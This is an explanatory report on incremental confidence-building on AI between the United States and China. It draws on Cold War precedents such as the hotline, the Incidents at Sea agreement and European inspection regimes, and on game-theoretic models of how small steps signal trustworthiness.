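# Incremental trust-building on AI between rival powers, and which areas of AI are less contested

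## AI rivalry and the case for starting small

Incremental trust-building on artificial intelligence (AI) is a diplomatic approach for rival states that cannot agree on broad limits to the technology. They begin with small, low-risk agreements, such as an emergency telephone line or a common list of definitions, in the hope of making larger ones possible. The approach comes from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline and agreed on rules for naval encounters despite their rivalry. The main rivals in AI are the United States and China. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold AI talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

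Whether the approach suits AI depends partly on what the two countries are competing over, and how closely.

### What the United States and China compete over

Companies build most of the technology. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American developers of frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time) against a changing group of dozens of developers in China. The Chinese developers include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Most of them release their best work as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run the model on their own machines. Governments cannot recall the parameters once they are public.

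The commercial contest is partly about price. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, describes a test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. The job cost $11.91 with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, and most of the seven models produced a fully working site. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase have adopted Chinese models. But China's six leading AI companies together still earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

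Developers need specialised chips both to train a model and to run it for users. 80,000 Hours estimates that the US has roughly sixteen times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese developers get much of their computing power by buying American chips, smuggling them or renting time on them abroad, because the US government restricts sales of the best ones.

The military contest is harder to observe. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre compared AI to the computer or the internal combustion engine in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Armed forces can use AI for recruitment, early warning or on the battlefield, so there is no single AI weapon to count. Before today's models existed, Horowitz and Scharre thought that military spending on AI was modest and that talk of an arms race was overblown. Kitsch Liao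 of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than an adversary.

### How close the models are

American models lead Chinese ones, and most careful estimates put the lead at three to eight months. On the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

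In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) assigned each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and modeled the chance that the model solves the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the American model had about twelve times the odds. CAISI estimated that the Chinese model was about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. Much of this difference comes from the choice of tests. CAISI included some that had never been public, and DeepSeek's model did worse on several that its developer had not reported.

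A more recent estimate of the lag is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The count was 93 days on December 3, 2026, up from 64 when Moonshot released the model a month earlier. An estimate of this kind grows daily until the next release, and it leaves out whatever the American companies have not published. Chinese state media prefer percentages. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3 percent in October, which is compatible with a lag of months. On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 8 percent below the leader and three months behind.

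The gap may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates it at up to nine months. The article attributes this to Chinese developers losing access to rented chips and American companies getting better at stopping distillation, the practice of training one model on the answers of a stronger one.

The exact length of the lead probably matters less for diplomacy than the fact that it is short. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation. The United States can believe that a lead of a few months is worth protecting, and China can believe that it is within reach.

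### Arms control and smaller measures

Arms control is an agreement that limits the number, type, testing or use of weapons. A confidence-building measure leaves the weapons alone and makes a rival's conduct easier to read or predict. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of inviting foreign observers to a military exercise that their government might otherwise find threatening. Horowitz and Scharre follow the scholar Marie-France Desjardins in sorting such measures into four groups:

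- sharing information and keeping lines of communication open
- inspections and observers
- "rules of the road" for military operations
- limits on the readiness and operations of forces

The last group comes close to arms control, but it governs what military forces do day to day and does not limit the weapons a state can own.

Verification means checking that a party does what it has declared or promised. Arms control depends heavily on it, because a state that gives up a weapon while its rival cheats is worse off than before. A hotline needs very little verification, since the caller can tell when the other government doesn't answer. Much of the appeal of small measures is that they require less trust between rivals.

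An even smaller step is a Track II dialogue, in which experts from rival countries talk unofficially. (Track 1.5 talks include both experts and officials.) The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019, and some of its members described their work in Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Horowitz and Scharre consider these talks low-risk because they commit no government to anything, which also limits what they can achieve. Their longer-term value may come from participants who later move into government.

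Advocates of the incremental approach want rival states to start by cooperating in the least contested areas of AI. An area is contested if a state that cooperates in it could lose an advantage, secrets or bargaining power to its rival.

### Where the proposals came from

Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, made an early version of the case for starting small. They looked for safety measures that the United States, China and Russia might all find useful. Their sequence, as set out in CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, starts with common definitions, followed by joint reviews of published research, Track II talks and shared standards for testing AI systems. Governments would consider passing safety techniques to a rival only if those steps went well. The last step has a Cold War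 precedent in permissive action links, coded locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States developed and offered to share. Gupta (2020), in *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)*, gives the general lesson as starting with small, concrete and tractable issues and working up to larger ones.

Horowitz and Scharre focused on armed forces. They suggested, among other things, that militaries publish how they test AI systems, mark autonomous vehicles to show how independently they operate, keep these vehicles out of certain areas, and agree on rules for encounters between the vehicles, similar to the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. They offered these as ideas for study, not as recommendations.

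By 2023 attention had moved to the general-purpose models behind chatbots, and a workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, listed trust-building measures for them. These were crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, published descriptions of models and their limits, watermarks for AI-made content, joint exercises (including attempts to make a model misbehave), and shared data and tests. Since companies own most of these models, Shoker and colleagues expected companies to carry out many of the measures themselves. They also said that such measures suit a fast-moving technology because few parties need to bargain, joining is usually voluntary, and governments can easily revise or drop a measure. The ease of dropping a measure is also a drawback if the purpose is to convince a rival that it will last.

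In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a recent Chinese case for starting small. Xiao argues that the language of an "AI race" rewards speed, makes sharing information politically awkward, and leads each side to read the other's precautions as hostile moves. A malfunctioning AI system can also look like a coordinated attack, and it acts so quickly that there is little time to find out which it was. Sweeping frameworks may be unrealistic under these conditions, so Xiao proposes four modest first steps: exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI systems, exercises on system failures and misreadings, a dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks, and work on ways to communicate about AI incidents. Over time, these might restore "a minimal level of trust".

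A second essay, *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), is more guarded. It says that people in the West tend to think rules and transparency build trust gradually, whereas Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a condition for cooperating at all. The essay proposes much the same steps as those above, but their purpose is "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". This differs from the American proposals in that an incident channel could achieve everything the essay hopes for without leading to broader cooperation.

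### Four premises

The full case for starting small needs four premises.

1. Some areas of AI threaten both rivals and give neither much advantage.
2. The rivals can reach agreements in those areas, and keep them, despite the rivalry.
3. Keeping them teaches each side something that makes harder agreements possible.
4. This happens faster than competition and technical change remove the basis for it.

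The first two would be enough to justify a hotline for its own sake, but all four are needed to justify it as a first step toward further cooperation.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from a Geneva security-policy centre, gives some support to the idea of shared threats. It finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. The main objection is that knowledge which makes an AI system safe also makes it reliable, so cooperation on safety could help a rival field better weapons, as Imbrie and Kania concede. Shoker and colleagues are less worried, because they regard safety and performance as separate lines of research and think developers can share one while withholding the other. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) finds less risk in non-technical topics, such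 as agreeing on which capabilities should cause alarm.

The two governments may be unwilling to reach agreements or keep them. Four years after CNAS published Horowitz and Scharre's list, the think tank's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) rated the potential for US–China cooperation in four domains. Catastrophic risks received the highest rating, "medium-low". The report recommended that the United States extend its lead.

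Xiao raises the doubt that, if Beijing wants trust before it cooperates, small agreements may never get far enough for anyone to learn from them.

The remaining difficulty is that building trust takes time. A government that believes its rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may fear that the rival will subjugate it. Mazarr describes this threat to stability in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Patient diplomacy would then have little to offer. Many in Washington would rather secure a larger lead before talking about restraint. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people there how large that lead would have to be and getting no clear answer.

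## Confidence-building measures and what they did in the Cold War

Governments began to use the term "confidence-building measure" in the mid-1970s, in talks about armies in Europe, but the practice is much older. Griffiths (2010), in *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building*, traces it to 1297, when the king of England and the count of Flanders agreed that their ships would fly identifying flags to avoid confusion at sea. Many proposals for AI copy Cold War measures, so the case for starting small depends a good deal on what those measures achieved.

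Cold War confidence-building measures fall into much the same groups as the modern proposals: communication, advance notice, observers and inspections, and rules of behaviour. The hotline of 1963 let leaders exchange messages directly. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Another US–Soviet agreement (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) set rules of behaviour for armed forces near each other and covered interference with command networks that could harm the other side's personnel or equipment.

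According to Griffiths, arms control deals with a rival's capabilities and confidence-building with its intentions. One agreement can do both. After a war in which both sides had built many warships on the Great Lakes, the United States and Britain exchanged lists of their ships and then, in 1817, limited each other to small vessels with a single cannon. The limit on cannon is long obsolete, but the habit of consulting has survived. Canada invoked the agreement in the early 1960s, when the United States considered putting ballistic missiles on the lakes, and the two countries held talks under it in 2006 about machine guns on American coast guard cutters.

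### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took most of a day to get from the American embassy in Moscow to the White House. Two days later, to save time, the Soviet government announced over the radio that it accepted a settlement. The two governments signed a memorandum on a direct communications link on June 20, 1963, and opened the line on August 30.

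The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, with no voice connection. Each leader wrote in his own language, and translators at the other end worked from the text, which made a mistranslation less likely and gave everyone time to think. The cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Operators sent test messages every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones, so that they would find any fault before anyone needed the line.

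Leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about twenty messages in six days. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and US carriers sent aircraft to investigate. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, where the aircraft were going and why, in case Soviet ships nearby mistook them for the start of an American intervention. Two days later, Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria. In December 1979, when Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter did not believe.

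The two governments used the hotline to send a reassurance, a threat and a false explanation, and it worked equally well for each. They evidently found it useful, since they added satellite links in 1978 and fax machines in the 1980s. But there is little sign that it made either government trust the other more.

### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet forces regularly harassed each other at sea, with ships bumping one another and pilots practising attacks on the other side's vessels. Griffiths describes two collisions in the Sea of Japan on consecutive days in 1967. They only dented the ships, but they led Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House, to suggest that captains might use their weapons next time. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making close passes of an American carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew, as Pedrozo (2012) recounts in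 *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

The United States had proposed talks two months before the crash, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs did the negotiating. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, they needed only two sessions of nine days each because the discussion was practical and stayed out of the political limelight. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on May 25, 1972. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the main rules:

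- Ships keep clear of each other and do not interfere with the other side's formations.
- Ships that are watching the other fleet keep a safe distance.
- Nobody simulates an attack, shines lights at a ship's bridge, launches objects towards a ship or performs aerobatics over it.
- Ships use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre close together, and warn others about submarines exercising nearby.
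- Each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

There are no limits on the size of either fleet, and no rules for submerged submarines that meet each other.

The navies send complaints through naval attachés in the two capitals and meet once a year to review the past year's incidents. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first meeting, in Washington in May 1973. Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel told the American delegation not to boast, not to look for secrets, and to admit that the Russians could be right. An airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and Weinel told the delegation's leader that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, though he never understood why he said this. The Soviet admiral decided that Weinel was honest. That month the two sides extended the ban on simulated attacks to cover merchant ships.

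The meetings helped the navies resolve recurring problems. When one kind of harassment became a pattern, the offended navy raised it at the next review. John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped the practices the Americans complained about, and that the Americans had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after a Soviet complaint. Winkler (2022) quotes these remarks in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

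The procedure came close to breaking down in April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan. The US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in eight days against the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea, and two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviet Union could call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the place to complain about violations. The Americans went to Moscow in May but declined the lavish social programme.

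The agreement faced a harder test in September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck. The United States protested under the agreement, the harassment ended, and American delegates found the Soviet side conciliatory at the next review.

Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement. The figure comes from an article by a retired admiral, Eric McVadon, and neither navy seems to have published a count to confirm it. Other accounts also describe a decline. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Pedrozo also gives the agreement part of the credit for the absence of serious incidents between the nearly 150 American and Soviet warships that gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during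 the October 1973 war.

The United States and China had less success with a similar idea. They set up regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, but in 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot. Griffiths doubts that the 1998 agreement did anything to prevent or resolve the incident. Pedrozo opposes copying the Soviet agreement for China, partly because Washington and Moscow both wanted their navies to sail freely, whereas Washington and Beijing disagree about what foreign navies may do near China's coast. He also argues that fishing boats and civilian agencies do most of the harassing, and a deal between navies would not bind them. AI agreements between governments could have a similar gap, since companies own most of the systems the agreements would cover.

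### Notice and inspection in Europe

On land, the main fear was that a large exercise could hide preparations for an attack. Thirty-five states addressed this in *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Smaller European countries had pressed for its military provisions, which were modest. States would announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead and could invite observers. The Final Act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* made compliance voluntary.

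The states wrote much stricter rules at a conference in Stockholm, which opened in January 1984. The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986) gives the full text and a history. The official adoption date is September 19, 1986, but delegates stopped the conference clock that evening to meet their deadline and finished three days later. The contemporary article *Accord at Stockholm* called the result the first arms control agreement since the SALT II treaty of 1979. But it did not limit weapons, so this report counts it as a confidence-building measure. Later versions, the Vienna Documents, built on it. The states adopted the first two on November 17, 1990 and March 4, 1992, according to a yearbook from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH (1997). The table uses the 1999 version.

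| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that need notice | Over 25,000 troops | At least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops for landings | At least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces; 3,000 troops for landings |
| Days of notice | 21 | 42 | 42 |
| Observers | Host may invite them | Host must invite them from 17,000 troops; 5,000 for landings | Host must invite them from 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,500 troops for landings |
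| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | Same, plus visits to check declared units |
| Largest exercises | No rule | Over 40,000 troops only if announced by November 15 of the year before; over 75,000 by November 15 two years before | No more than one exercise over 40,000 troops in three years |
| Soviet (later Russian) territory covered | 250 km from its European borders | Everything west of the Urals | Everything west of the Urals |

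Inspections were the largest change. Under the Stockholm rules, a state that doubted a neighbour's compliance could name an area and give its reasons. The neighbour had 24 hours to reply, and a dispute about the reasons could not delay the visit. Up to four inspectors could enter the country within 36 hours of the request. They had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air, with their own cameras and maps, and could return to it as often as they liked in that time. The host could keep them out of sensitive sites, but not out of areas where large exercises could take place. No state had to accept more than one inspection a year from the same country.

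The United States made the first inspection in August 1987, when it sent four officers to a Soviet exercise near Minsk. In October a Soviet team inspected a NATO exercise in Turkey.

The rules also had a gap that mattered later. A state did not have to give 42 days' notice of an exercise if its own troops did not know about it in advance. It could wait until the exercise began to announce it, and had to invite observers only if the exercise lasted more than 72 hours. The exception was reasonable because armies need to practise for surprise, but it also gave governments a legal way to assemble a large force without warning.

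### Declarations that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange yearly declarations instead. Members would list their high-security laboratories, report unusual outbreaks of disease and encourage scientists to publish and meet. In 1991 they added vaccine factories and past weapons programmes to the declarations.

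For about three decades, fewer than half of the members sent in a declaration in a typical year. In 2011, for example, about 70 of 165 did. The share passed half only around 2021. States faced no penalty for failing to submit one, and many of those that took part allowed only other governments to read their answers.

Concealment was a bigger problem than low participation. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the beginning while secretly running a biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The declarations did not expose the programme, and defectors did much more to reveal it. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

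A satellite can photograph a tank division, so a state that gives false notice of an exercise runs some risk of discovery. A laboratory that makes weapons, however, can look much like one that makes vaccines when seen from outside. Declarations about laboratories could reassure a state about a neighbour it already trusted, but they were not much use against a state determined to cheat. Published descriptions of AI models, which Shoker and colleagues list among their confidence-building measures, would have the same weakness if nobody could check them.

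### Did the measures build trust, or follow it?

Relations often improved before the two sides agreed on confidence-building measures. The naval talks opened in Moscow in October 1971, the same week that the two governments announced Richard Nixon's visit, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Delegates to the Stockholm conference spent the first eighteen months arguing about its purpose, because the Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations and NATO wanted specific obligations. The State Department's history credits the 1985 summit between Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev with giving the conference a push, but says a serious result looked possible only when the Soviet Union signalled in late summer 1986 that it would accept inspections. Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce the burden of military competition.

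The Helsinki measures had done little to improve relations in the meantime. They were in force when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. In September 1981, during the crisis in Poland, the Soviet army gave notice of a huge exercise, Zapad-81, but left out the number of troops, which its neighbours most needed to know. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many specialists remember 1988 to 1998 as the golden era of their field. The Cold War was ending then, so almost any agreement would have looked successful.

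The best evidence on the other side comes from the navies. If détente, the easing of tension in the early 1970s, had been the only reason incidents fell, they should have become common again when it collapsed. Yet in 1983, one of the tensest years of the Cold War, Lehman said that this part of relations with the Soviet Union was getting better. This is one official's judgement, and the *Harlan County* affair shows that the rules did not always hold. Still, a thaw can't explain an improvement in 1983, so the agreement, and the yearly meeting in particular, very probably had an effect of its own.

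It is harder to show that trust spread beyond the navies. At the 1980 review, the Soviet delegates kept pointing out that it wasn't the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. Captain Edward Melanson, an American delegate whom Winkler quotes, thought the Soviet Navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. That gave its admirals a reason to protect the agreement but not to want limits on missiles.

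The method did spread. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven other NATO members that signed their own incidents-at-sea agreements with Moscow. The yearly review meetings also helped settle at least one legal dispute. In 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships that were asserting a right of passage off Crimea. Four months later both sides' admirals discussed the incident frankly at the yearly meeting, and their recommendations led to a political agreement the following year.

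There is a better case that the Stockholm agreement helped lead to larger ones. In September 1986 the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors watch its troops, with no right to refuse them. Fifteen months later it signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles and required much more intrusive inspections. Talks on limiting tanks and artillery in Europe opened in Vienna in March 1989, under the same CSCE process and in the same month as talks on further confidence-building measures. This is the order one would expect if incremental trust-building works. But Gorbachev made all these choices, and he might have accepted missile inspections without the earlier troop inspections. Stockholm may have given the Soviet army some practice at hosting inspectors, and it probably made the next step easier to justify at home, but there is no way to know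 whether it was necessary.

James Macintosh, a Canadian scholar whom Griffiths discusses, spent years classifying these measures and came to think that the classification missed the point, because the process of improving a relationship matters more than any measure it produces. In his view, policy makers have to begin that process intending to make a hostile relationship at least somewhat better. The history fits his view quite well. Rivals usually needed a political opening to sign an agreement, and a good routine could then keep it working after the opening had closed.

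The naval case supports one premise of incremental trust-building on AI, that rivals can keep a narrow agreement through years of bad relations. The evidence is weaker that keeping such an agreement makes harder ones possible. It comes mostly from Stockholm, where a change of leadership explains much of the progress.

### How the system came apart

The largest of the European agreements, the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty, limited each bloc to 20,000 tanks and set similar ceilings for artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment by 1995. The limits were based on two blocs, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved and several of its members joined NATO. Russia and the NATO members could not agree on how to bring an updated version into force. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in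 November 2023, after which the NATO members suspended theirs.

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let each member fly unarmed aircraft over the others' territory and take photographs that all members could obtain. Members made more than 1,500 flights. The United States left in November 2020, after complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Russia left in December 2021, so the treaty remains in force without its two most important members.

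Russia found ways around the Vienna Document while it remained in force. In February 2014, as its forces were about to seize Crimea, Russia held a surprise exercise of about 150,000 troops, using the document's exception for exercises held without warning. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for an exercise, just below the 13,000 that would have required observers. Western governments thought the true number was several times higher. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask about the Russian forces on its border. Russia did not answer, and invaded less than two weeks later.

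New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*). According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the United States and Russia now have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972.

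Some smaller measures have lasted longer. Alberque and colleagues find that agreements to give notice of missile launches have been durable, and they want more countries to join such agreements. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending launch notices even as it suspended New START. The Incidents at Sea Agreement also remains in force, although its condition is less clear. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that the U.S. and Russian navies met in Naples in June 2016 after a series of close Russian passes. The pandemic prevented the 2020 review, and the U.S. Navy announced another in 2021, which seems to be the latest on public record. Winkler, writing three months after the invasion of Ukraine, did not expect anyone to celebrate the agreement's fiftieth anniversary, but thought its negotiators had just such a war in mind.

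The confidence-building measures that have survived are narrow, cheap to run and useful to each side even if it distrusts the other, and they require very little of either government. Their survival shows that small measures can last through a bad relationship, but it is much weaker evidence that they can repair one.

In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The official Chinese version, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), begins with a commitment to maintain strategic stability, which usually means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first. Four short points follow, on reforming the United Nations, producing more fuel, restraining international courts and avoiding nuclear war. In the last, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought"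 and promise talks on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The White House published its own copy the same day, titled *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which lists the United States first.

The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms control talks. Vladimir Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused to join three-way limits because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on it, as Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*. The five main nuclear powers repeated it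 in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

A three-way dialogue on nuclear risks would still be new, and China's agreement to take part would matter if the talks begin. So far the three governments have promised only to talk. The declaration provides for no new hotlines, launch notices or inspections, and it does not mention AI.

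## What a small step can tell a rival

The other signatories learned very little about a government's intentions from its signature on the Shenzhen declaration, because a government would have signed whether or not it meant to keep its word. Many of the small steps proposed for AI have the same weakness. This matters for the third premise of the case for starting small, that keeping an easy agreement teaches each side something that makes a harder one possible.

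### Trust as a probability

Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) defines trust as a state's estimate of the probability that its rival prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting it. A state with that preference is trustworthy, and one that would rather exploit its rival is untrustworthy.

Trust in this sense differs from goodwill, because a government can dislike its rival and still believe that the rival would rather cooperate than cheat. It also differs from predictability, because a state that takes every chance to cheat is predictable but shouldn't be trusted. Confidence-building measures make a rival more predictable, which may or may not lead to trust. Trust also differs from verified compliance, because inspectors who count a country's tanks learn what it has done, but not what its government would do if they left.

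Nicholas Wheeler (2008), a scholar of international relations, thinks this definition leaves out too much. Following the philosopher Martin Hollis, he argues that purely self-interested actors can never give up a chance to benefit by exploiting others, so trust requires a willingness to put one's own advantage aside. That may well describe trust between friends, but Kydd's definition has the advantage for rivals that it can be used in calculations.

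### When cooperation is worth the risk

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets S, the worst outcome, and the state that exploits it gets T. For a trustworthy state, R is larger than T.

Let p be a trustworthy state's trust in its rival, and assume that a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will not. The state can expect pR + (1 − p)S if it cooperates and pT + (1 − p)P if it refuses. Cooperating is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S), which rearranges to:

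p ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

P − S is what the state loses if its rival exploits it, and R − T is what it gains by answering cooperation with cooperation. Suppose R = 4, T = 3 and P = 1. (The numbers here and in the next few paragraphs are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for real governments.) The state needs trust of at least 6/7, or about 0.86, if exploitation would be a disaster (S = −5), but only 0.5 if it would be an annoyance (S = 0).

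A shared list of AI definitions is close to the second case, because if a government agreed to one and its rival ignored it, the government would have lost only some meeting time. An agreement to stop training larger models is closer to the first, because a rival that cheated could take the lead. This is the strongest reason to begin with the least contested areas.

### What a step reveals

Suppose a government's trust in a rival is 0.5, and the rival takes a conciliatory step that 90% of trustworthy states would take and 30% of untrustworthy ones. Out of 100 such rivals, 50 would be trustworthy and 45 of those would take the step, as would 15 of the 50 untrustworthy ones. So 45 of the 60 rivals that take the step are trustworthy, and the government's trust should rise to 0.75. A second step of the same kind raises it to 0.90, which is above the 0.86 needed for the risky agreement described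 earlier.

If untrustworthy states would take the step 85% of the time, trust rises only from 0.5 to 0.51 after one step and to 0.53 after two. It would take 32 such steps in a row to pass 0.86. Even this is an underestimate, because the calculation treats every step as independent evidence, and a government that joins a working group for show will probably come to the second meeting as well.

The least contested steps need the least trust, but a rival also learns the least from them, because a hostile state would take them too. A rival learns more from a step that puts at risk something a hostile state wants to keep, because such a state would be less likely to take it. Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s are the usual example. A Soviet leader who planned to expand would hardly have made them, and they eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers in the West.

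More informative steps also reduce trust more when the rival declines. A refusal would cut trust from 0.5 to about 0.13 in the first example, but only to 0.4 in the second. A government that proposes a demanding first step may therefore worsen relations, particularly if the rival refuses out of fear.

### Stakes that are neither too low nor too high

Kydd argues that a suitable first step always exists, however little the two sides trust each other. He models two rounds of the game, with larger stakes in the second. His central condition is that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Both lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only untrustworthy states give something up by not exploiting the rival first.

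*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out the model with simple payoffs. A trustworthy state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival, while an untrustworthy state gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploiting its rival. Either kind gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if its rival exploits it. In the first round, these payoffs are multiplied by α. Both states start with trust t, which is below one half in this example.

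An untrustworthy state might cooperate in the first round in order to cheat in the second. Cooperating first lowers its payoff by α, whichever kind of rival it faces. With probability t, the rival is trustworthy and the state gains 2 by cheating it in the second round. The state therefore no longer benefits from this strategy once α reaches 2t.

A trustworthy state that cooperates in the first round gains α + 2 over the two rounds if the rival is also trustworthy, and loses α if it is not. The risk is worth taking if t(α + 2) ≥ (1 − t)α, so α can be at most 2t/(1 − 2t). When α is between the two limits, only trustworthy states cooperate in the first round, so each side learns whether the other is trustworthy.

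| Trust at the start | Smallest first stake that reveals anything conclusive | Largest first stake that a trustworthy state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.67 of the second | 2 times the second |
| 0.20 | 0.40 of the second | 0.67 of the second |
| 0.10 | 0.20 of the second | 0.25 of the second |

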